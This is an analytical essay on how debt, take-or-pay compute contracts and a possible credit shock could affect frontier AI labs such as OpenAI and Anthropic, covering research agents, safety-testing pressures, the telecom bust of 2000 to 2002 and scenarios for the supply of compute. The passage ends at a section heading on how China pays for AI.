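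*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Some researchers also complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

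The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. If 1,000 researchers each used that much, the total would be $600 million a year, a little over 1% of the $50 billion or so that OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than its list prices. But agent use there has recently been doubling about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Six more doublings would bring the total to $38 billion, so this growth can't last much longer unless agents take a large share of the chips that now serve customers or run experiments.

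A lab has to pay for these agents itself, whereas customers can cover the cost of longer answers. Agents also replace people more directly than they replace chips. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But a credit shock reduces compute, and more labor can make up for that only if the two are substitutes. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, ten times the labor still leaves the lab 5% short, before counting the chips the agents need.

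The best evidence that agents can speed up progress is still METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled, and it tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs.

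METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but it observed agents at a lab whose compute was growing rapidly. Nobody has yet tested whether agents can make up for compute that a lab expected and didn't get.

### What survives a shortage of money

A lab keeps the methods it already has even if its funding falls. It could also keep improving its data and, if it is behind, learning from stronger models, since neither requires a larger training run. Inference scaling would continue wherever customers pay enough to cover the cost of the chips. Work on methods that need large experiments, or that help only larger models, would shrink with the budget. Research done by AI agents would also shrink if the lab had to choose between running the agents and serving customers.

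A rough calculation suggests how much delay better methods could prevent. Suppose training compute, which usually grows fivefold a year, grows at half speed for two years. In the basic slowdown model, this delays progress by one year. If methods kept improving tenfold a year regardless, the delay would be about five months. If 88% of their improvement depended on compute growth, as in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of the past, the delay would be about 11 months.

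The five-month figure is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that researchers need no additional compute for experiments. The 11-month figure may be too pessimistic, because better data and reinforcement learning may depend less on scale than the switch to transformers did. The delay would be shorter than five months only if methods improved faster than they did before the shock. Of these substitutes, only AI research has shown signs of speeding up that improvement, and it also requires chips.

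## Debt and computing contracts as pressure to earn quickly

A lab that finds ways to use less compute must still pay for the compute it has already ordered. Its largest fixed obligations are take-or-pay cloud contracts, which require it to pay for a minimum amount of computing whether or not it uses it. It also has leases on chips and buildings, and ordinary debts on which it must pay interest and repay what it borrowed by set dates.

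Fixed obligations can turn a moderate fall in revenue into a loss. Suppose a lab earns $100 million and spends $70 million on compute and $20 million on everything else, leaving a profit of $10 million. If revenue falls by 20% and the lab can cut its compute bill by 20% too, it still makes $4 million. If it has to pay the full $70 million, it loses $10 million.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay

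Anthropic had to disclose its finances in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so most figures for it come from people who have seen its accounts or its presentations to investors.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts, but Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven deals worth $630 billion, of which 70% by value is non-cancellable. Very little of this is spending on Anthropic's own property. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its signed leases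 that had not yet started came to $321.4 billion.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend on computing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases in June, and that many of them can use less or leave with little or no notice.

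Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion for cloud capacity whether or not it uses it, but it pays only as they deliver, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A late data center therefore delays the bill as well as the compute. Anthropic can also defer some of its chip rent by using $42 billion of notes from Broadcom, described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). It pays no cash at first, but the 9% interest compounds, so the full amount would grow to about $65 billion if left unpaid for five years.

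A lab can avoid long commitments, but it pays more for compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost it significantly more than its multi-year ones. Anthropic named this as one of two main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

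OpenAI's plans are of a similar size, but it loses far more money. In February 2026 it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July presentation put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion, 43% more. The July figure may be higher partly because it covers more kinds of spending. Between May and July, OpenAI also lowered its forecast of cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Planned spending could rise while forecast cash burn fell because partners are paying for much of the construction.

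OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). For 2027, it forecasts a burn of $40 billion and revenue of about $105 billion, three times its 2026 revenue, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

Revenue would have to start growing again for that to happen. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). If revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout 2027 and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn about $95 billion instead of $40 billion. OpenAI would probably spend less than planned, because it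 would need less compute to serve customers, but it could cut only as much as its contracts allow.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | about $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Latest annualized revenue | about $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |
| Free cash flow | about –$45 billion expected for 2026 | +$3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 |
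| Compute and infrastructure | $856 billion planned for 2026–2030 | $895.4 billion committed over about two decades |

The last row compares a plan with signed contracts that cover a much longer period, so it doesn't show which company has promised more per year.

### The yearly cost of $34.5 billion of chips

The equipment debt behind Anthropic's TPUs shows how quickly growth can change the burden of fixed payments. At an average interest rate of about 6%, based on Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's rent has to cover equal repayments of $8.2 billion a year for five years.

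That rent equals 91% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, 17% of the $47 billion it had reached by May 2026, and 10% of October's $81 billion. Revenue growth made the deal affordable within five months. If revenue had stayed flat, Anthropic would have had to pay most of the rent with investors' money.

The calculation assumes that the borrower takes all the money on the first day, that Anthropic's rent exactly covers the repayments, and that the chips have no resale value afterward. In practice the lenders release the money in stages, so the early payments are smaller. The figures also leave out the cost of buildings and electricity.

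Repaying even an interest-free loan would require $6.9 billion a year, and repaying over three years at 6% interest would require $12.9 billion. Cheap credit therefore only slightly reduces the pressure to earn quickly.

The chip debt is only one of many bills. Anthropic had $69.8 billion of commitments falling due in the year from September 2026, equal to 86% of its annualized revenue in October. It has plenty of cash to cover a shortfall for now, but it told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also said it expects its growth rate to fall.

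### How debt could change a lab's decisions

Economists have long disagreed about whether debt makes managers behave better or worse. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to waste it on expansion, and that debt can discipline them by forcing them to pay the cash out. A lab under this discipline would drop products that don't sell and research that its managers pursue mainly for prestige.

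Stewart Myers showed in 1977 that debt can also stop a company from making good investments, a problem now called debt overhang. Suppose a lab owes $10 billion next year and is equally likely to be worth $14 billion or $6 billion by then. If it is worth $6 billion, the lenders take everything. Its shareholders could pay $1 billion for research that is certain to add $1.5 billion of value. They would get that $1.5 billion only if the lab did well, so they would receive $0.75 billion on average for their $1 billion. They would therefore refuse to pay, even though the research is worth more than it costs.

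Jensen and William Meckling had pointed out in 1976 that debt can also reward gambling. Suppose the lab is worth exactly the $10 billion it owes. If it finishes testing its next model before release, it will be worth $10.5 billion. If it releases the model immediately, it has an even chance of being worth $14 billion or $5 billion. Immediate release is worse on average, at $9.5 billion. But shareholders get only $0.5 billion by waiting and an average of $2 billion by gambling, because the lenders bear the loss if the gamble fails.

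Applied to a frontier lab, the theories lead to different predictions.

| Theory | Release schedule | Safety testing | Long-term research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt as discipline (Jensen) | Faster for products that sell, with weak ones dropped | Kept where it protects sales | Cut unless the payoff is clear |
| Debt overhang (Myers) | Slower for products that need new money | Cut if the benefits come after the debt is due | Cut even when worthwhile |
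| Debt as a reason to gamble (Jensen and Meckling) | Rushed | Shortened | Shifted toward long shots |

Debt overhang and gambling matter mainly when a company might fail to pay its debts. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion in early December, so its shareholders have much more to lose than its lenders do. OpenAI's investors also value it at far more than its debts. Both problems would become more serious if those valuations collapsed.

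Jensen expected debt to matter less as a source of discipline for fast-growing companies without spare cash, because they have to keep raising money from investors anyway. OpenAI fits that description.

None of the theories covers the largest safety concern, which is harm to people who neither own the lab nor lend to it. A lab can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so it may take too little care even if it has no debt.

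### Advertising, prices and releases

Advertising in ChatGPT is the clearest example of OpenAI seeking more revenue. Free users use compute without paying for it, and advertising earns money from those who might never subscribe. OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue rose from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The higher figure is inflated because it scales up sales from Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. Even so, it is only about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue.

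In early December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as the company's main measure of success until it goes public. Discounting means giving money less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1 billion of revenue in five years counts as about $620 million today, and at 20% it counts as about $400 million. If OpenAI's discount rate reflects the return investors demand, a higher cost of capital makes projects that take longer to earn revenue look worse, even if the projects themselves haven't changed.

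OpenAI's advertising and the new measure both look like attempts to satisfy shareholders. The company needs to sell shares, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that investors' second-largest concern, after trust, is how it will make money from its consumers. The computing contracts are a large part of why OpenAI needs shareholders' money. Debt is a weaker explanation for the advertising, and competition is a poor one, because ads make ChatGPT less pleasant to use than a rival without them.

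Price cuts are easier to attribute to competition. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. A lab paying for idle chips would have a reason to cut prices, because it could serve more customers at almost no additional cost. But Anthropic was renting expensive extra compute that quarter, so it was probably not trying to fill idle chips. It was facing cheaper rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September and matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad set of tests at 40% of the cost per task. Nineteen days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which performed almost as well as Fable 5.1 on most tasks and also cost 40% as much.

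Anthropic's computing contracts probably explain some of the discounts. Kahn reports that it increasingly offers lower prices to companies that promise a minimum amount of spending over several years. Instead of earning as much as possible straight away, Anthropic gives up some revenue now for steadier income to help pay its fixed bills.

OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, may have been rushed. It came out in mid-November, about two months after GPT-6, and some early testers wrote scathing reviews. On release day, chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI still had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to use. People close to the company blame the model's weak reception for much of the flat revenue, so if financial pressure did hurry the release, it backfired.

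But other labs kept a similar pace. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, soon after Opus 5.5, and Google released two Gemini 4 models about five weeks apart. Google has a large, profitable business outside AI, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September. Because companies with different finances all released models quickly, competition is a more likely cause of the pace than debt. Debt could still speed up the whole industry if one lab hurried because it needed money and the others hurried to keep up.

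### Compute for research

The share of Anthropic's compute spending that goes to research seems to have risen as computing contracts grew. It should have fallen if fixed obligations pushed labs to favor products over research. Press reports suggest that research and training took about 60% of the company's compute spending in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Kahn reports, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so research took 80% of the total.

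The $9.7 billion may be the total for both uses, since Tully's quarterly figures add up to about that much. Research would then have taken about 75% of it, still a larger share than in 2025. The two years' figures come from different kinds of sources, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The increase also happened while investors were supplying money freely. Anthropic's conduct shows that a lab can sign huge contracts without shifting compute away from research as long as outside money and revenue keep growing.

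OpenAI hadn't visibly cut research by the autumn either. In the four weeks to October 18, each researcher running experiments ran 1.68 times as many as in the previous year's baseline period, according to Huxiu. OpenAI was also spending on its own chip, Jalapeño, and on consumer devices, which suggests it could wait for returns. However, its revenue was only beginning to stall then, and Brockman's new measure came later. If OpenAI moves researchers or compute to products in 2027, that will be stronger evidence of financial pressure than anything it did in 2026.

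### Testing and safety commitments

The best-known report of shorter safety testing predates OpenAI's largest computing contracts. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, when some had previously had several months. People involved blamed competition with other labs. Later that month OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both cases suggest that the pressure came from competition more than debt.

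In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't have adequate safety measures ready in time. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Investors and lenders were arranging tens of billions of dollars for Anthropic at around the same time, so money could have played a part. Kaplan's explanation doesn't settle whether it did, because a company would rather blame its rivals than its finances.

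*Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (RealClearMarkets, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "the pressure to survive economically while also keeping our values is just incredible." He was describing a conflict, and didn't say that Anthropic had compromised its values.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that going public has at least changed how Anthropic talks. He argues that the company's prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as ruling out most kinds of slowdown unless the whole industry takes part. Lawyers write a prospectus to sell shares without inviting lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic will act.

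OpenAI wrote in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do safety research, and that this had hurt it competitively. It was seeking $30 billion from investors at the time, so its need for money didn't prevent the pause. But GPT-6 was selling well that month, and we don't know whether OpenAI would do the same with flat revenue.

Anthropic may soon face a similar choice. It warned in its amended filing that it may "imminently" reach the point where its safety policy counts AI as dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger additional safety rules. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to speed up AI development. Its plan for paying its bills therefore depends partly on the same acceleration that would trigger those rules.

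Anthropic's unusual structure protects it from some of this pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Ordinary shareholders also can't outvote the founders or the trust that elects most of the board. But control over the board doesn't stop a supplier with a take-or-pay contract from demanding payment. It also doesn't protect funding that depends on growth, such as the $30 billion of promised money that Google can tie to revenue targets.

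### Revenue as a source of independence

Labs reply that earning money supports research and safety instead of competing with them. Friar said in December that OpenAI makes money in order to develop AI, rather than investing in AI simply to make money. This argument has some merit. A lab that covers its own costs depends less on investors and can keep researchers and compute on work that no customer would pay for. Without revenue, OpenAI would need even more outside money and would probably have less freedom to pause.

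The argument works only if the lab spends some of the additional revenue on safety or keeps enough in reserve to wait. It can just as easily use that revenue to support larger computing contracts, which then require still more revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose ninefold between the end of 2025 and October 2026, and the company committed to spend far more than it earned.

Anthropic's reserves would nevertheless let it delay a model. In October its annualized revenue was growing by $10 billion a month. If it held back a release for three months, and revenue stopped growing for that time and then resumed growing at the same pace, it would lose about $27.5 billion of revenue over the first year. That is about a ninth of the combined total of the cash and credit it had in September and the $100 billion or more it raised by going public in November. The estimate is pessimistic, because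 sales of existing models would probably keep growing.

OpenAI would find a similar delay harder to afford. It expects to burn $40 billion of cash in 2027 even if revenue triples, and any revenue it lost by waiting would increase that amount.

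## Which developers survive a financial shock

A financial shock would hit the frontier labs unequally. Anthropic could afford to lose several months of revenue growth, but OpenAI probably couldn't. Some people who have written about an AI crash expect it to slow progress for everyone, because labs need more money every year to keep improving their models. Others expect weak companies to fail and rich ones to take over their chips, staff and customers cheaply, which would slow progress less.

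### Slowdown or consolidation

A reader of a post by the writer Benjamin Todd about a possible crash in AI shares argued that a crash would slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. The reader's reasoning was that compute and better methods drive AI progress, that both have improved because investment and the number of researchers have grown exponentially, and that a crash would break both trends. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone, since Apple held more than $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so losing some of it would have done little harm.

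Polar, a commenter on Remmelt's *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), pointed out that a slowdown could also drive investors away, which would deepen the slowdown. Remmelt expects the failure of one leading lab to bring down others, because most AI companies lose money and depend on investors' belief in future profits.

Todd replied to his reader that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. A cut in capex might take a couple of years to affect progress, and new advances might have attracted more investment by then. The reply persuaded the reader that a downward spiral was less likely. Todd also thought that AI shares could crash without investment falling much, because the hyperscalers' revenue doesn't depend heavily on the economic cycle. He added that this had seemed more plausible when he wrote the post, before companies borrowed so much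 to pay for compute.

Knight Lee, another commenter on Remmelt's post, argued that labs probably wouldn't all fail at once, that larger companies would buy any that failed, and that people would keep using AI. Lee still put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%. Mitchell Porter pointed out that Google has plenty of money and that OpenAI and Anthropic have rich patrons in Microsoft and Amazon. Those patrons have more reason to help now than when Porter wrote in April 2025, because the two labs account for about $1 trillion of the hyperscalers' contracted future revenue.

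Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that after a crash, companies with enough money and conviction could buy compute at a steep discount and perhaps speed up their research. It also says that a crash would probably delay advanced AI if it scared off investors who want ordinary financial returns. The effect on the pace of AI therefore depends mostly on whether total investment in compute would fall or richer companies would buy what weaker ones could no longer afford.

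### How stronger companies could gain

Compute becomes cheap only when supply exceeds demand. In late 2026, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a credit shock alone would make compute scarcer and probably raise rental prices. Labs with long-term, fixed-price contracts would then have an advantage. If demand for AI collapsed instead, rental prices would fall, and those labs would be locked into paying more than the market rate.

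Vladimir Nesov, who also commented on Remmelt's post, argued that a glut would hurt data center owners much more than labs. A lab can cut its spending on training and research at short notice. The owner of a data center has already paid for the chips and needs years of rent to recover the money, so it will usually accept a low rent. If a lab's compute budget and the price of renting chips both fell by half, the lab could use as many chips as before. Nesov thought losing the tech giants' support was a greater danger to labs than a glut.

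Labs have less of this flexibility in late 2026 because many of their contracts require payment whether or not they use the compute. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, judging by the ratio of its revenue to that spending. About $5 billion of that went to short-term contracts. If compute rents halved, Anthropic could save around $2.5 billion a quarter on those contracts, but it would still owe the agreed price for the rest. A new lab without long contracts could rent all its compute at the lower price if it could find investors.

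Companies that own both chips and labs could also use surplus chips themselves. A commenter on LessWrong's *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* expected Google, Microsoft and Amazon to use unrented chips for their own projects or those of partner labs. Direct competitors can also rent compute from each other. Contrary Research's *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive the AI Boom* notes that Anthropic has agreed to rent compute from xAI.

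Three deals in 2024 are a small precedent for how rich companies absorb weaker developers. In March, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. In June, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and part of his team. In August, Google rehired Character.AI's founders in a deal reported at about $2.7 billion. All three startups survived but largely stopped building their own large models. Adept said that continuing to do so would have required a lot of attention to fundraising.

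These deals show that a buyer can get what it wants from a lab without taking on the whole company. But they happened during a boom, when the buyers had plenty of cash, so they don't show what the same companies would do in a crash. If a lab went bankrupt, its researchers could leave within weeks, whereas a bankrupt telecom company's cables stay in the ground while its creditors negotiate.

### The telecom bust of 2000 to 2002

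Telecom companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fiber-optic cable. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied the traffic at the time, told Transformer that it was only doubling each year. Over five years, traffic that doubles annually grows 32-fold, compared with 100,000-fold if it grows tenfold each year.

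*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the telecom boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. US businesses cut their spending on computers, communications equipment and software by almost 17% in 2001 and raised it only slightly in 2002. By 2003 this spending was growing by 21% after inflation. These figures probably understate the telecom bust because they cover other technology too. *After the Telecommunications Bubble*, a 2003 OECD paper, found that telecom companies' cuts severely damaged equipment suppliers but had a fairly small effect on the wider economy.

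Covad, NorthPoint, PSINet and Rhythms filed for bankruptcy in 2001, according to CNN Money (2001). AT&T bought some of NorthPoint's assets, and WorldCom was buying some of Rhythms'. By July 2002, Global Crossing, 360networks, KPNQwest and Williams had also filed. WorldCom went bankrupt that month after an accounting fraud, so a company that buys assets from failed rivals may not be safe either.

Bandwidth prices fell even faster than investment, dropping more than 90% within two or three years on most routes (Beckert 2002, *Bandwidth price collapse*). Companies could come out of bankruptcy with networks that had cost them a tenth as much as building new ones, then undercut rivals still repaying their debts. One chief executive argued that companies would almost need to go bankrupt to stay competitive. Owners of more specialized equipment lost nearly everything. Investors put about $6 billion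 into Iridium's satellite phone network and sold it for $25 million, according to Caslon Analytics.

In mid-2001 companies were using only about 5% of the fiber, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported. Traffic that doubled every year would have filled the rest in a little over four years. On some routes the glut lasted much longer, partly because better equipment let each fiber carry more traffic. Companies laid ten cables across the North Atlantic between 1998 and 2003 for $10 billion, according to International Business Times' *Hibernia Networks Bets Speed Of New Fiber Optic Cable Will Win Customers*. The next one didn't open until September 2015.

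That twelve-year gap exaggerates how long the glut lasted, because cable companies were also turning to underserved regions such as Africa and Asia (Equinix, *Hibernia Subsea Cable Clears a Tougher Path to Offer Lower Latency*, 2015). Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, had the impression that companies never used much of the original fiber because better fiber became available, although they ran some of the new fiber through the old empty conduits.

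### Why chips are different from fiber

Newcomers could buy fiber cheaply after the telecom crash and use it for decades, but AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy researcher at Princeton, argues in *When it all comes crashing down*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that cheap three-year-old chips wouldn't let newcomers challenge the tech giants, because the giants can afford the latest hardware.

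If 95% of AI chips were idle and demand doubled every year, most of the idle chips would be obsolete before anyone needed them. But if half were idle and demand grew 2.5-fold a year, all of them would be in use in about nine months. Cheap compute would therefore be a brief opportunity, mainly for labs that had cash at the time.

Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, told Transformer that many data centers built for training would be hard to reuse, partly because they are far from customers. A reader replied that distance matters little for most chatbots. A signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT at the time took around 530 milliseconds to start answering. If the reader is right, labs could use remote sites to serve customers after a crash and free up other chips for research.

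The telecom bust also differed in that most fiber was idle in 2001, while AI chips are scarce in late 2026. The largest buyers of AI chips have profitable older businesses, whereas many of the failed telecom companies did little except build networks. These differences make a collapse on the telecom scale less likely while demand for AI stays strong. But labs have already promised to pay for compute, and the internet companies that later benefited from cheap bandwidth had made no such promises before the crash.

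### Gartner's forecast for neoclouds

The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in October that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. It expects cost pressure to rise and thinks most neoclouds lack a distinctive business model. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) reports the calculation behind Gartner's wider warning. AI providers are on course to spend about $7 trillion on infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. To cover that, pay for the financing and earn a 12% return, data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030. Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion, and less than half of AI revenue would go to companies that own much of the infrastructure.

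The gap of $4.9 trillion probably overstates the eventual losses. The calculation appears to include everything companies spend through 2030 but none of the revenue they earn later, and a chip bought in 2029 could keep generating revenue for several years. Gartner still expects some permanent damage, and says more than $4 trillion of assets on company balance sheets could lose value through 2032 if spending continues at its current pace.

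In June, Gartner had forecast that neoclouds would win 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030. Both forecasts could be right if a few large neoclouds survive and buy the others. As its title indicates, Contrary Research's report expects only 20% of neoclouds to fail, but a neocloud can also lose its independence by selling itself at a profit. Chips keep running when a neocloud changes owners, so these forecasts are a less useful guide to how much compute there will be than to who will control it.

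### Four shocks, from mild to severe

The table shows estimates of how four shocks would affect the world's supply of AI compute if each lasted two years. The estimates assume that supply starts at 100 units and would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, reaching 625 after two years. They ignore chips that wear out. The delay is how much later supply reaches its new level than it would have without the shock.

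| Shock | Who stops or shrinks | Who continues | Compute after two years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates two points higher | Landlords and developers with thin margins | All frontier labs, hyperscalers and most neoclouds | 590 | 3 weeks |
| No credit for weak borrowers | Most neoclouds and small developers | Hyperscalers and labs with strong backers | 573 | 5 weeks |
| Share-price crash | Smaller labs, and possibly OpenAI | Google, Anthropic and hyperscalers, with smaller plans | 436 | 5 months |
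| Hyperscalers forced to cut | Labs that depend on outside money | Probably Google and Anthropic, with slower growth | 220 | 14 months |

For a shock in December 2026, the two years would start around late 2027, when chip deliveries would begin to fall short.

If borrowing costs rose from 6% to 8%, a one-gigawatt site would cost about 7% more per year under the loan formula used earlier. If budgets stayed fixed, as in the table, companies would buy about 7% less new compute. Some landlords would cancel projects, but no frontier lab would have to stop.

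If only weak borrowers lose credit, the estimated delay in the table is five weeks. This is based on the assumptions that weak borrowers normally add a fifth of new compute, in line with Gartner's forecast of neoclouds' market share, and that stronger companies take over half of what the weak borrowers can no longer build. If nobody took over any of it, the delay would be more than two months.

CoreWeave would be vulnerable to a financial shock because it depends on a few customers and must keep refinancing. Schmedders reports that Microsoft accounted for about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and that one of CoreWeave's loans lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. To finish repaying that loan, CoreWeave would have to renew those contracts or find new customers. However, Nvidia has promised to buy its unsold capacity until 2032. OpenAI would suffer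 more than Google because some of the developers that supply OpenAI still have to raise most of their money.

A share-price crash would make it more expensive for OpenAI to raise the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027. That is about 3% of a company worth $1.25 trillion but 16% of one worth $250 billion. Existing shareholders would probably give up even 16% if the alternative were bankruptcy. But new investors might refuse to invest at any price if they doubted that anyone would fund the next round.

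A lower valuation for OpenAI would also affect its investors. DSHR's Blog (2026) explains that companies such as Amazon and Nvidia counted the rising value of their stakes as income, so they would have to report losses if that value fell. Such losses use no cash, but they could lead shareholders to demand lower spending. After Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, it spent about a fifth less in 2023 than it had first planned.

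In the table, new compute falls 36% below plan in a share-price crash, assuming that all strong buyers make a similar cut and weak borrowers add nothing. Even so, a cut of a fifth would leave the hyperscalers' 2027 capex at about $880 billion, more than they spent in 2026.

In the most severe shock, hyperscalers can't borrow and must pay for capex from operating cash. Planned capex for 2027 is about $1.1 trillion, and Brill forecasts free cash flow of about minus $200 billion, so operating cash would cover roughly $900 billion. If a recession also reduced operating cash by a quarter, they could afford about $675 billion, 13% less than they spent in 2026. That would still buy as much new compute as in 2026 if chips offered 15% more computing power per dollar. The table assumes that the industry adds as much compute in each of the two years as it did in 2026.

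Hyperscalers could set off such a crisis without missing a payment. Schmedders argues that even a cut in their spending plans could lower the value of many investments that depend on them, and lenders might then refuse to finance new projects. The company that owns Meta's Hyperion campus has only $1.12 of cash coming in for every $1 due on its debt. Meta can leave when its leases there come up for renewal every four years, but it must pay the difference if the site then sells for less than an agreed price.

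A single lab could avoid some of the delay by using a larger share of the world's compute. To stay on schedule, it would need 1.4 times its planned share after the share-price crash in the table and 2.8 times after the cut by hyperscalers. A lab that had planned to use 15% would need 21% after the crash or 43% after the cut. The smaller increase looks achievable, since much of the world's AI compute is still outside the top labs. At most two labs could each reach 43%. Takeovers can also make up for lost growth only once, because a lab that already controls most of the available chips can expand its compute only as fast as the total supply grows.

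### Fewer labs and the pace of progress

In the basic slowdown model, a lab whose share of compute stayed the same would reach new capabilities later by the amount shown in the table. The model doesn't include competition, which could also change if several labs failed.

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition speeds up innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1940s that large companies with market power can better afford research. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate, because the profits from its new product partly replace those from its old one.

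Schumpeter's argument applies to AI because so much research requires compute. If two equally large labs merged and kept all their chips, the merged lab would have twice the compute of either one. For a lab whose compute normally quadruples every year, doubling is a one-time gain of six months' growth. The merged lab could also avoid duplicating experiments.

Arrow's argument applies to releases. Without competition from GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic could have waited longer before releasing Claude Opus 5.5, which undercut its own more expensive model. But a lab with no close rival might release models less often while still improving them internally, so its research wouldn't necessarily slow down.

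How a financial shock affects the pace of frontier AI depends largely on which labs fail. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace for the whole industry. If so, losing several smaller developers would hardly change it. If OpenAI failed, Anthropic would still have to compete with Google, and many of OpenAI's researchers would probably join one of the two. Progress would then depend more on how much compute the survivors could buy than on how many survived.

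A smaller number of labs would also try a narrower range of ideas, which might matter more over several years than in the next generation of models. Remmelt suggests that a crash could have the opposite effect, because cheap compute and less pressure to release products could let the remaining researchers explore new kinds of models. They might find some that need much less computing power and data.

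## What a Western credit shock would do to the US-China balance

A credit shock in the United States and Europe would probably slow American labs more than Chinese ones. But Chinese labs would struggle to take advantage of it, because they can't get enough advanced chips. China's largest technology companies have also begun to raise money from some of the same lenders and shareholders as their American rivals.

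### How China pays for AI

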